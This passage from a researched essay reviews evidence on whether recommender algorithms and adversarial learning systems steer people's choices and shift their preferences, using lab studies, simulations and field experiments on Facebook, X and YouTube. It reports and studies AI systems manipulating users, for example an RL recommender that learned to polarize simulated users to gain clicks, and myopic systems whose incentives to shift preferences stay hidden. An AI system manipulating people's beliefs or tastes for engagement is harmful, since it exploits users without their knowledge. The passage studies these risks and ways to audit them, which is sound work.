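An optimized schedule lost nearly all its power when it was designed for the wrong kind of learner. Dezfouli and colleagues found the same thing. The adversary they built for people got a Q-learner to choose the target only 55% of the time, and the one they built for Q-learners got the model of people to choose it only 58% of the time. The exploitation theorems often assume that the optimizer knows the learner's rule, and these results suggest how much that assumption matters. But a few hundred people's choices were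 enough to build a useful model, at least for a task this simple.

The organizers then tested the competition entries on 3,521 people. According to *Behind RaCaS*, an account by a member of the winning team, the best entry got people to choose the target 69.8% of the time. The team's best fixed schedule reached about 64%. The winning entry adapted to each person's choices, but its design came from a hunch about psychology. When the team tried earlier designs on colleagues, people kept saying they had figured out the pattern. So the team gave the target's rewards a pattern that people could pick up, with gaps that lengthened as a person stuck with the target, and made the pattern less predictable whenever the person switched.

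The hand-designed entry therefore did about as well as the neural-network adversary, although nobody ran them side by side. This makes the second premise easier to satisfy in one way, because steering people in this task didn't require an exceptionally good learner. But the task also provides little evidence that machines have a special advantage. A platform's advantage would have to come mostly from scale, since no team of psychologists could adjust a schedule for each of a billion people.

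People also differ in ways that an average of 70% doesn't show. In *Attractor Inversion* (ICML 2026), George, Iyer and colleagues studied adversarial steering in the same two kinds of task, two-option choice and the attention test. They fitted very small recurrent networks to people's behaviour and looked for fixed points, the tendencies at which a person would settle if the same thing kept happening to them. In the choice task, the adversary changed how people responded to going unrewarded but left their responses to rewards largely unchanged. The fixed point for one of the options moved from −0.24 to 1.11. If these values are log-odds, the chance of making a given choice rose from 44% to 75%.

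About 36% of people resisted the steering, and they tended to have been nearly indifferent between the options beforehand. Baseline behaviour predicted susceptibility fairly well, with a correlation of −0.60. George and colleagues propose using this to audit real systems by fitting a small network to each user's behaviour logs and flagging anyone whose fixed point drifts outside the natural range. The idea is attractive because it wouldn't require access to the platform's algorithm, but an auditor would still need the logs and would have to know what natural behaviour looks like. On a service that has ranked everyone's feed for years, it's not obvious where to find people whose behaviour the ranking hasn't already affected.

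### When people punish the other player

People can punish bad treatment, and often do, unlike the naive learner that M-FOS exploited. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 biology students play 60 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a computer program, without telling them what kind of opponent they faced. Some programs were extortionate, rewarding cooperation but keeping most of the gain, much as M-FOS had. The others were generous. They also rewarded cooperation but were not designed to earn more than the person.

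Each player got 30 cents if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 cents and the cooperator nothing. Against the harsher of the two extortionate programs, someone who always cooperated could expect to make about 19 cents a round and the program about 37. In practice, people made about 13 cents and the program 19. They gave up about a third of what they could have earned and cut the program's earnings roughly in half.

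Across all the games, people cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortionate programs and 67.7% against generous ones. The extortionate programs beat their human opponents, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people who faced extortion refused to cooperate at all.

Hilbe and colleagues think a concern for fairness was an important reason, and more than half of the participants said that equality had influenced their decisions. A simpler habit of returning good treatment for good and bad for bad could also explain much of the result. People cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% of the time after it had defected. Someone with this habit will punish an extortioner even without recognizing the strategy. Under either explanation, anyone who assumed that people only maximize their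 own payoffs would have chosen the less profitable strategy here.

This protection depends on how much power each player has. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players held a stronger position than their partners. When players could be replaced, the stronger players who extorted averaged 27.1 cents, against 22.1 for those who didn't. The partners of those who extorted averaged 16.1 cents instead of 22.1. Players chose whether to extort, so other differences between them may account for part of the gap. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that attempts at extortion succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the other games, cooperation broke down.

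Money from outside the game can also weaken the effect of punishment. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, people who extorted their partners earned less from the game than generous players, and earned more overall only after a €10 bonus. They didn't become more cooperative when their partners fought back. Ad-funded platforms are only loosely similar. Their money also comes from outside their relationship with the user, but advertisers pay only while users keep watching.

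Users are also less able to punish a platform than the students were to punish a program. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can see the other's move and work out its payoff. Someone scrolling through a feed doesn't see what the platform made from the last ten videos, or what it would have shown them if it had ranked videos by some other goal.

### Users who train the algorithm

Recommenders learn from users' behavior, so users can try to influence what they are shown by changing how they behave. In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) distinguish naive users, who respond to each recommendation without considering how their response will affect later ones, from strategic users, who consider what the algorithm will infer. A strategic Facebook user might not click on an interesting post because doing so would bring too many similar posts.

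Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, studied this behaviour with a music player they built. They gave participants different information about how the recommendation algorithm worked, and different incentives concerning how their actions would affect later outcomes. They concluded that strategizing is common. In a survey after the experiment, nearly half of the participants said they did it on real services, and some said they ignored content they liked to avoid getting too much of it. This shows that many people are not naive in the theory's sense, but not that their strategies work. People who skip songs they like also miss music they would have enjoyed.

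Strategic behaviour can also help a platform. In the 2023 model, it raises the platform's payoff if the algorithm is fixed and users' interests are similar enough to the platform's, because users supply cues that the platform would otherwise miss. But it also makes the data misleading, since behaviour under one algorithm no longer predicts behaviour under another. A platform might respond by tracking something people control less consciously, such as how long they pause on a post, but users who learn of this can start managing their scrolling too. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry argue that a platform would do better to choose an algorithm that users have no reason to game, and suggest offering users a choice of algorithms and better ways to give feedback.

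Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how far ahead users whose impulses conflict with their interests have to plan for this to be worthwhile. In one example, someone opens a music service at work and wants calm music, but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. They decide deliberately whether to start listening, but impulse determines how long they continue, and the singer's songs keep them listening longer. The service maximizes listening time and updates its guess about the user from what they accept or refuse.

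If enough other users want the singer, the service plays those songs by default. The user can change this by refusing them, but every refusal means missing something they would have enjoyed a little. Suppose each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1. The user's effective horizon is then 1/(1 − γ) steps, and refusing is worthwhile only if

1/(1 − γ) > value of calm music / (value of calm music − value of the singer)

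If calm music is worth 10 and the singer 8, a user who refuses the singer loses 8 once and gains 2 at every later step, so refusing is worthwhile only over a horizon of more than 5 steps. If the singer is worth 9, the horizon must be more than 10 steps. A user with a shorter horizon accepts the default every time, and in Shirali's terms the algorithm has then aligned the user with its own objective. The required horizon is therefore longest when the tempting option is almost as good as the better one, although each mistake is also smaller in that case.

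A button for showing disinterest can reduce the burden even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. Suppose the singer's songs hold the user's attention twice as long as calm music does, and pressing the button lowers the user's payoff by 1. The required horizon then falls from 5 steps to 3.5, because the user can show what they want and still listen to some of the singer's songs. X gives users a similar option by counting mutes and blocks against a post in its formula.

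Shirali assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how users of each type behave. Real users may realize only afterwards that they wasted an evening, which probably makes steering the algorithm harder than the formula implies. Cen's survey and Shirali's model are compatible, since a user could easily plan far enough ahead to skip a song but not far enough to change the feed.

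Users sometimes act together instead. On TikTok, X and YouTube, large groups have encouraged people to interact deliberately with content they think the algorithm suppresses. A game-theoretic analysis of these campaigns gives conditions under which they improve some users' recommendations without making anyone's worse. It assumes a recommender that learns preferences imperfectly, and tests the strategies on data from the book site Goodreads. Under common assumptions about what the recommender maximizes, an effective campaign also raises the recommender's payoff. In those cases the campaign corrects an error that was hurting both users and the platform. This doesn't show that users could make a platform give up something profitable.

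### From two buttons to a feed

Dezfouli called his research "theoretical" in a news release from CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where he worked. Steering people was easier in the laboratory than it would be on a platform. The two-squares task gave them only two options, nothing else to do and no rival service to switch to. The adversary controlled every reward, and with a cent at stake each time, people had little reason to be suspicious or think hard. A recommender chooses from items that other people made, and its users also hear about things from friends and can put the phone down. Most of its influence on a given evening will be lost among these other factors.

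The laboratory also imposed limits that platforms don't have. The adversary in the choice task had only 100 rounds with each person and no record of their earlier behaviour, and it had to divide its rewards equally between the squares. It trained on a simulated person, and its success rate dropped from 76.4% with the simulation to 70% with real people. A platform may have years of data on each user, and it can run experiments on its users and correct its model when they respond differently than it predicted.

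A feed can also change while its users are still learning how it works. *Evaluating Models of Human Behavior* compared how well people learned in a security game against computer opponents that followed a fixed strategy, randomized, or adapted to them. People had the most difficulty with the adaptive opponent.

The second premise seems likely to hold for small, repeated choices that people make without much thought, such as whether to watch one more video. These choices are the most like the ones in the experiments, and users lose too little on each to make planning ahead seem worthwhile. The premise is much less certain for choices that people consider carefully, or where they can see that the other side is treating them badly. We also can't tell from the experiments how large the effect on a platform would be, because a shift from 50% to 70% in a choice between two identical squares can't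 be converted into minutes of viewing.

The experiments also ended as soon as the steering stopped. Dezfouli's participants pressed one square more often while the adversary arranged the rewards, but nobody checked whether they would still favour it once both squares gave rewards at random.

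## What counts as changing a preference, and why a system would do it

The third premise of the extraction argument requires a preference shift, meaning a change in how a person values their options. A participant in Dezfouli's experiment could learn to press one square more often without coming to like it more, and that would not be a preference shift. A platform's log records only clicks, which new options, new beliefs and new habits can all change while people's preferences stay the same.

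### Five explanations for the same log

Suppose a music service adds jazz to the playlists of a woman who has always listened to rock, and over six months jazz grows from none of her listening to half. A video service starts showing videos meant to make people angry about politics to a man who used to watch cooking shows, and they also grow from none to half of his viewing in six months. At least five different changes could have produced either increase.

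| What changed | Jazz listener | Outrage viewer | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | She already liked jazz, but the service had none | He already liked such clips, but the service had none | The person would have chosen it beforehand if offered |
| Beliefs | She has read that jazz helps people concentrate | He thinks a law he fears is about to pass | The behaviour stops when the person learns that the belief is false |
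| Knowledge of a taste already there | She had never heard jazz and loved the first album | He had never seen such clips and enjoyed the first one | Liking is strong from the first few tries, and more exposure doesn't raise it |
| Habit | A jazz playlist starts whenever she opens the app | The clips play automatically on his bus ride | The behaviour fades when the cue disappears, and ratings never rose |
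| Taste | Jazz bored her at first, and now she prefers it | The clips upset him at first, and now cooking shows bore him | Ratings of the same items rise with exposure, even with options, information and cues held constant |

To make these observations, a researcher would have to ask people to rate the same set of tracks or clips before and after the feed changes, and offer them a choice outside the app, where nothing plays automatically. The researcher would not have to judge whether jazz is better for a person than outrage.

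Discovering a taste and acquiring one are the hardest to tell apart. A researcher could randomly assign some rock listeners 20 jazz tracks and others 200. If the taste was there all along, both groups should end up liking jazz about equally. If exposure creates the taste, the people who heard 200 tracks should like it more. This test isn't conclusive, because someone might need to hear 100 tracks before they can tell whether they like jazz. In that case, there may be no right answer about whether the taste was already there. Several of the changes can also happen to the same person. The outrage viewer might start watching because of a false belief, keep watching out of habit, and end up with a taste for outrage.

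Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos, so Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. A well-chosen new item can therefore help distinguish between two explanations that fit the click history equally well. A platform could similarly test the outrage viewer by offering him an angry video about an unfamiliar subject. If he is only worried about one law, he will probably skip it.

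Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, and in their simulation a user's hidden interests are just the chances of clicking on each kind of article. Much of the formal work on preference shifts is similar, so the "preferences" it models could equally be beliefs or habits.

Platform-wide figures are even harder to interpret because users come and go. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, separate changes in people's interests from changes in who uses the service. Inflammatory content might attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away, which would raise the average interest in outrage without changing anyone's tastes.

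### When steering pays

Suppose a viewer watches 30 minutes a day. The platform could steer them towards a kind of video they don't much like yet. They would watch 10 minutes less a day for 20 days, then 45 minutes a day after that.

| Day | Total minutes without steering | Total minutes with steering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 |
| 20 | 600 | 400 |
| 33 | 990 | 985 |
| 34 | 1,020 | 1,030 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 4,000 |

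Steering leaves the platform 200 minutes behind by day 20, but it then gains 15 minutes a day and pulls ahead on day 34. A myopic system doesn't steer, because steering yields 20 minutes today instead of 30. A system that maximizes the total over 100 days steers, as would one with any horizon of at least 34 days.

Steering is less attractive if the platform discounts the future or might lose the viewer. With no end date, a system that gives each day about 4.5% less weight than the day before gains about as much from steering as it loses. If the viewer might get fed up and leave for good on day 20, steering raises the expected 100-day total only if the chance of leaving is below about 28%.

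The extra 15 minutes could come from a new taste, a habit, or a false belief, and the platform would earn just as much in each case.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give an example in which the user's evaluations do change. Bob at first values exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, but exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who then values each further exposure at +100. A recommender that maximizes the sum of his reactions as they occur will convert him if its horizon is longer than two steps. They argue that, under weak conditions, this kind of objective creates an incentive to influence people once the horizon is long enough. Shortening the horizon is only a partial remedy, because it can create incentives for other kinds of influence.

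A platform can also sacrifice engagement now for more later without trying to change what users like. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Competition Affect Exploration vs. Exploitation?*, model a recommender that doesn't know a user's tastes and learns them from the user's responses. A forward-looking recommender shows more niche content than a myopic one because it learns more from the responses. Profit falls at first and rises later, although the user's tastes never change. A dip in viewing followed by a rise is therefore not evidence of steering. Moving the viewer to a service with no record of them could help show whether their tastes had changed. If the gain came from the old platform's knowledge, it should disappear, but a viewer who had acquired a new taste would look for the same videos.

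Competition weakens the incentive to explore in this model, because users can switch to another service. If users care only about the present, the myopic algorithm becomes the best one. Competition probably has a similar effect on steering, since 20 dull days are a bigger risk when users can easily open another app.

### A recommender that learned to polarize

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a program would find a strategy like this without anyone designing it. They used reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward. They say a recommender exploits "user tampering" if it ever makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations didn't affect users' preferences.

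In their simulation, the recommender showed each user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and earned a point for every click. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other sources. Seeing articles from the opposing side raised users' chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%.

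With left-wing users, the program inferred their preferences during roughly the first quarter of the session. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which initially reduced expected clicks by about 0.3 per article. For the second half, it switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists couldn't be polarized in this simulation, and the program showed them what they already preferred. Kasirzadeh and Evans found the same strategy when they tested the program on user types not included in its training.

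The result depends heavily on how Kasirzadeh and Evans designed the simulated users. Based on some studies of social media, they assumed that opposing views polarize people, and the program learned to exploit this. A crude recommender that chose sources at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever had done best, did about as well. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept leading to the polarizing strategy even though a less manipulative one was nearly as good. But it is also a problem for the fourth premise, which requires the changes in users' preferences to raise the platform's payoff. In this simulation the changes seem to have added little, although the crude recommender would also have polarized some users by accident.

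### How myopic systems can shift preferences too

Making a system myopic should remove the incentive in the 30-minute example, but Krueger and colleagues showed that this can fail. They call an incentive hidden when a program behaves as if the incentive didn't exist, and they looked for changes in training that would reveal it.

In one test, a program plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. A myopic program, which considers only its immediate reward, should always defect, and simple myopic programs almost always learned to do so. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, which trained many programs in parallel and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations, the programs often cooperated, although each one still learned only from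 its immediate reward. One likely reason is that programs that had been cooperating had higher scores when the outer loop chose which ones to copy. With a different learning method, some myopic programs kept cooperating even without an outer loop.

A company's A/B tests can act as an outer loop of this kind, even if its ranking model is entirely myopic. In the 30-minute example, the company would reject steering after a two-week test, because it would yield 280 minutes of viewing, against 420 without it. After a 60-day test, the company would keep steering, with 2,200 minutes against 1,800. If the company compared only viewing on the last day, steering would win any test of at least 21 days.

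Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which seeing an article always increased a user's interest in that topic. The outer loop made the recommender more accurate sooner and made users' interests drift faster and further. Their remedy was to keep moving each program to a different environment so that it couldn't collect the rewards of its own earlier actions. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

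Preferences can also drift through a feedback loop, in which a recommender shows people what they clicked on before and they come to like it more. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, simulated users with a separate interest score for each item. For about half the items, a click raised the score slightly and ignoring the item lowered it by the same amount. For the rest, the effects were reversed. If a user starts out clicking on an item of the first kind 73% of the time, and each response moves the score by 0.01, the gains outnumber the losses. After roughly 160 showings, the click rate reaches about 88%.

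One recommender in the simulation always showed the five items the user currently liked most. It did no planning, but both the feed and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to a few items. Interests drifted even faster under a recommender that chose the items with the fastest-growing appeal, which maximizes clicks in the long run. They drifted more slowly under two recommenders that did some exploring, and slowest under one that chose at random. Interests drifted even under the random recommender because the rule for how they change has no stopping point.

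### How preferences move in the models

The size and direction of the drift depend on the rule a researcher chooses. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern (2022) represent a person's tastes in a common way, as a preference vector, which is a list of numbers with one for each feature of the content, such as a genre or theme. Each item has its own vector for the same features. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives the person's affinity for the item, which ranges from −1 to 1 because both vectors have a length of 1.

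After the person consumes an item, the preference vector p moves according to

new p = p + η × (affinity for the item) × q, rescaled to length 1

where q is the item's vector and η controls how easily preferences change. People move towards items they like and away from items they dislike. Suppose η is 0.1 and the jazz listener starts with an affinity of 0.5 for a certain kind of jazz. If the service plays her nothing else, her affinity rises to about 0.83 after 10 plays and 0.97 after 20. If she had started at −0.5, the same playlist would have taken her to −0.97.

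In this model, the recommender can maximize affinity simply by finding something the person likes at all and repeating it. Steering would then take very little skill, which would make the second premise less important. But the model leaves out boredom. Dean and Morgenstern themselves mention evidence that people tire quickly of very similar recommendations, and someone who hears the same track 20 times in a row may never want to hear it again.

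They also designed an algorithm that keeps a person's preferences close to where they started. It recommends a mix of items whose sideways pulls roughly cancel out. This requires a sufficiently varied catalogue, and the recommender must know the person's initial preferences or infer them from the person's reactions. In this model, a recommender can serve content that people enjoy without moving their tastes very far.

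Two more recent models give people a baseline opinion and the option of using the service less. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), opinions run from −1 to 1, and a person who clicks on everything ends up at

η × (original opinion) + (1 − η) × (opinion in the recommended content)

Here η measures how strongly the original opinion holds. With η = 0.4, someone who starts at −1 and sees only content at +1 ends up at 0.2. Someone who gradually cuts down their use drifts back to −1. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) draws on hedonic adaptation, the idea that people return to a baseline after a temporary change. It identifies conditions under which users prefer to ignore some recommendations, even though they then consume less content.

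The models therefore differ in what happens when someone stops using the app. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, a preference stays where the last recommendation left it, while in the 2025 models it can return to the baseline. If people are more like the users in the 2025 models, a researcher who measured the outrage viewer's tastes only after a long break might conclude that nothing had happened, even if those tastes had been different for six months. The researcher would need to measure tastes both during and after exposure.

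### Comparing a feed with a random one

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way for companies to estimate these shifts before releasing a new recommender. They also represent tastes as a preference vector. Nobody can observe this vector, so the researchers infer it from people's choices, assuming that people are more likely to choose items they value more.

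They trained a neural network on the lists users had seen and the items they had chosen. The network estimates each user's next preference vector from their history, and the choice rule uses that vector to predict their next choice. To test a new recommender, they have it produce a list, simulate the user's choice with the network, add that choice to the history, and repeat. This estimates how the user's preferences would develop under a recommender that no one has used yet.

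The next problem is deciding which shifts to worry about. Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" that they are willing to trust and flag anything that departs far from them, without trying to define good and bad shifts. One safe shift is no change from a user's initial preferences. The other is the change that would occur with a random recommender, which they treat as an approximation to having no recommender. Their metric scores a recommender's content by the user's current preferences, by the user's initial preferences, and by the preferences the user would have developed with a random feed, then adds up the three scores.

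They compared an RL policy that maximized long-term engagement, a myopic policy, and an RL policy trained with a penalty for departing from the safe shifts.

| Policy | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| RL with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

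The ordinary RL policy scored highest when judged by users' current preferences, but slightly below zero when judged by their initial preferences. Its total across the three scores was 35% lower than the myopic policy's, which was 40% lower than the penalized policy's. The size of the second gap is not surprising, because Carroll and colleagues trained the penalized policy to maximize those same scores. The penalized policy also had about 30% less engagement than the ordinary RL policy, a loss large enough for a company to notice.

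Carroll and colleagues simulated all the users because they needed to know users' true preferences to check their estimates, and these can't be observed directly in real people. They gave the users similar initial preferences and made those with certain tastes more predictable, so that a recommender could gain by moving users towards those tastes. They acknowledge that they chose this setup so that an RL system would act on the incentive to shift preferences, and that real settings may differ. The percentages therefore don't estimate what any platform does to its users.

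The method could still be useful because it needs only the kind of records platforms already have. When Carroll and colleagues calculated the metric with the trained network instead of the true preferences, the ordinary RL policy's score rose from 6.33 to 8.91. The estimate therefore understated the problem, but the penalized policy still scored well above the ordinary one.

The random baseline is harder to defend. Jiang's simulation shows that a random feed can itself cause drift, and a person without a recommender would get suggestions from friends and radio stations, not random ones. A random feed would also play very little jazz, so the metric would probably flag the jazz listener as well as the outrage viewer. Carroll and colleagues accept that their approach will penalize some harmless recommenders. They also describe their preference vector as a hidden cause of immediate behaviour,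 so the metric can't distinguish a new taste from a new habit.

### Steering on purpose

In most of these simulations, the shift is a by-product of maximizing engagement or accuracy. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, instead rewarded recommenders for changing simulated users' political beliefs, one to polarize the users and another to depolarize them. Sparr presents this as a warning about future uses and doesn't claim that any platform does it. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) describes a recommender that steers simulated learners towards an outcome close to the best for the whole group, varying its recommendations over time, as M-FOS had to. The recommender influences what these programs learn to do, and its method doesn't depend on changing a person's tastes.

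Some newer work uses "steering" to mean controlling the feed. *From Knots to Knobs* (2026) finds the parts of a recommendation model that correspond to a concept, such as a genre, and strengthens them so that more items of that kind appear. The method is meant to stay consistent with the model's original estimate of what the user likes. It could supply the jazz in the example, but that wouldn't show whether the listener's taste then changed.

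*SteerEval* (2026) is about letting users control their recommendations by editing a written description of their tastes. They might do this to correct a mistake, get more variety, or pursue a long-term goal for the kind of person they want to become. A rock listener could write that she would like to learn to enjoy jazz. If it worked, her taste would have changed at her own request, but a comparison with a random feed would probably still flag the change.

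## What field experiments show about recommenders and preferences

In simulations, users' tastes change because a researcher wrote a rule that makes them change. Testing whether real recommenders change people's tastes requires experiments on people, and most of the large experiments so far have measured political attitudes instead.

### The ideal test

The best test would begin with people who have never used the service. Researchers would ask them to rate a fixed set of items and choose among those items without a recommender. They would then randomly assign people to the platform's recommender or a plain feed for several months. Finally, they would remove both feeds, clear everyone's follow lists and viewing histories, and repeat the ratings and choices immediately and again months later.

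Differences in options or old habits would then be unlikely to explain the result. If the people who had the recommender now chose angry political clips over cooking shows more often than the others did, they would probably have acquired or discovered a taste for the clips, but the researchers would have to ask about beliefs separately.

Ratings alone can't show that a recommender changed what people like. In a 2013 laboratory study, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues showed people a predicted rating for a television programme before they watched it. People rated the programme higher when the prediction was set too high and lower when it was set too low, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Someone who saw a high prediction may have enjoyed the programme no more than anyone else and only reported a bigger number. If a recommender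 learned from these ratings, its own errors would look like correct predictions.

None of the experiments below meets all the conditions of the ideal test.

### Turning a ranked feed off

During the 2020 US election, Meta worked with outside academics on several experiments on its feeds. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first for three months. A control group kept the ranked feed.

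People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both services. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook, 48.1% of the content they saw came from politically like-minded sources, against 53.7% in the control group. The share from untrustworthy sources was more than two-thirds higher, and they saw almost half as much uncivil content. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, opinions on issues or affective polarization (the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one).

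Other experiments in the project had similar results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment that cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. The cut had no measurable effect on any of eight attitude measures, including ideological extremity and belief in false claims. In another experiment, researchers removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds and again found no significant difference in polarization.

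These are good experiments, but they test the third premise only weakly because most participants had already had long exposure to ranked feeds, which Facebook and Instagram had used for years. If that exposure had given a man a lasting taste for political outrage, three months of chronological posts might leave the taste intact, and the researchers would see no change. They would also see no change if the ranked feed had never affected him. The results are therefore evidence against effects that fade within three months of turning the ranking off, but they provide very little evidence about effects that last longer.

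The chronological feed used for comparison wasn't neutral either. *What can we learn from the first studies*, a Tech Policy Press article, argues that Facebook's stock of posts only works well with ranking, since a chronological feed doesn't penalize people who post constantly. Switching to this feed reduced incivility but increased untrustworthy content, so opposite effects on attitudes could have cancelled out. According to Iyer, people in the chronological group also spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so they replaced some of Facebook's recommendations with those of other platforms.

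Taking people off the service altogether may have larger effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, who later ran an experiment on X, cite a 2018 study in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarization. In 2020, researchers studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, some of whom they had deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election. Deactivation lowered self-reported net votes for Donald Trump, but the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. People who leave Facebook also stop seeing friends' messages, groups and advertisements, so these experiments can't isolate the effect of the ranking.

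### Turning one on

The experiment closest to the ideal test ran on X in the summer of 2023. Users could choose between a chronological tab, with posts from accounts they followed, and an algorithmic one, which added posts from strangers and changed the order. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recruited active US users through the survey company YouGov and randomly told each to use one tab or the other for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

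| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Prioritized issues that matter to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
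| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on changed every outcome in the table, while switching it off had no significant effect on any of them. Switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index that combines all the questions about policy and current events. If opinions follow a bell curve, this would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the true effect could be much smaller or nearly twice as large. The shift occurred mostly among Republicans and independents. Partisanship and affective polarization didn't change in either direction.

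The people who switched to the algorithm ended up close to those who had been using it all along. Seven weeks seems to have been enough to catch up, but the two groups had chosen different feeds beforehand and may have differed in other ways. Users of the chronological feed were older and more often college-educated. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data to match the groups on characteristics like these and got much the same results. They acknowledge that they couldn't rule out personality differences, such as a stronger desire for control among people who had deliberately turned the algorithm off.

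Gauthier and colleagues think people's follow lists explain much of the asymmetry. The algorithm showed users posts from conservative activists, and some users followed them. Among the posts people would have seen on the chronological tab, the share from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60%) higher for those who had switched the algorithm on. Someone who later turned the algorithm off would keep seeing those accounts. This could also explain the null results at Meta, where people kept their friends and pages when they lost the algorithmic ranking.

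But nobody in the experiment turned the algorithm on and then off again. The people who turned it off, and who were found to have kept their follow lists, had mostly been using it since long before the study began. So although turning the algorithm off didn't reverse people's views, the experiment doesn't show whether those who moved to the right in the summer of 2023 would have moved back. A third stage, in which the newly switched users returned to the chronological feed with their original follow lists, would have brought the experiment much closer to the ideal test.

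It's also unclear how much of the change was in people's preferences. A worse opinion of Zelensky could come entirely from new beliefs about him. The follow lists are better evidence, because following someone is a choice about what to see in future. Still, a conservative who follows an activist he had never heard of may have discovered a source that suits the tastes he already had. The follow-list figures also cover only the people who shared their account names, 556 of them in the group that started on the chronological feed.

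### Raising and lowering hostile posts

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the position of one type of post in X's algorithmic feed and left the rest of the ranking alone. Their browser extension used a language model to identify posts that expressed any of eight antidemocratic or hostile partisan attitudes, then moved these posts up the feed for some participants and down for others. The experiment ran for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, with 1,256 participants.

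People who saw less of this material felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 0-to-100 scale, and people who saw more of it felt about two points cooler. The extension reordered posts without deleting any, and one of the researchers told Northeastern University that participants couldn't notice the change.

According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the researchers compared the effect to about three years of ordinary change in affective polarization in the US. Two points sounds like a lot in this comparison partly because the national average moves slowly. The ten-day experiment doesn't show whether another ten days would have added as much again, or how long the feelings would last once the feed went back to normal.

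The experiment is strong evidence that what a feed ranks highly can affect how people feel, even over a short period and on a measure that did not change in the Meta studies. It is much weaker evidence about X's own algorithm, because Piccardi and colleagues chose which posts to move and in which direction. When Gauthier and colleagues tested the algorithm X used in 2023, affective polarization did not change.

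### Twenty minutes of slanted videos

Critics have often accused YouTube of leading viewers towards extreme views, either by surrounding them with similar opinions or by recommending steadily more extreme videos. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested both ideas in four experiments on 8,883 people, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

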